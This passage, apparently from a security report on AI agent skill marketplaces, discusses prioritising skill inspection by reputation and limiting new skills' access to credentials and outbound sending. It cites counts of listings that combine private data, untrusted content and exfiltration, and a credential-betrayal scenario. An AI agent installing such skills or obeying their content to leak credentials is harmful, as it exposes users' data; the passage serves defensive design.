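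### Deciding what to inspect and what to allow

Reputation is more useful for deciding which skills to inspect than which ones are safe. A reviewer should start where the likely damage is greatest, which depends on the chance of harm, the number of users and what the skill can do. Popularity, a recent update, a new owner and a publisher without a track record are therefore all reasons to inspect a skill sooner.

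Pandey and colleagues found that 628 of their 6,309 listings combined access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. One person would need about two months to read all 628 at half an hour each. A marketplace could start with those that have many users and changed recently. A review limited to suspected malice would miss most of the potential damage, because 1,306 listings with high or critical exposure had a benign verdict, while 315 had a threat verdict.

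An agent can also use reputation to limit what a new skill or version may do at first, which is a practical way to make newcomers build a record before they get full access. It could run a new skill without access to credentials and ask the user before the skill sends anything out. In the betrayal example, if only 10 of the 100 users with valuable credentials gave the skill access to them, the gain would fall from $5,000 to $500, less than the $1,060 cost of starting again.

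Time alone should not remove these limits, because an attacker can wait. An inspection of the current version or independent reports about it would be better reasons to relax them. Even then, as with Metere's verification levels, the extra freedom should apply mainly to actions that the system can undo.
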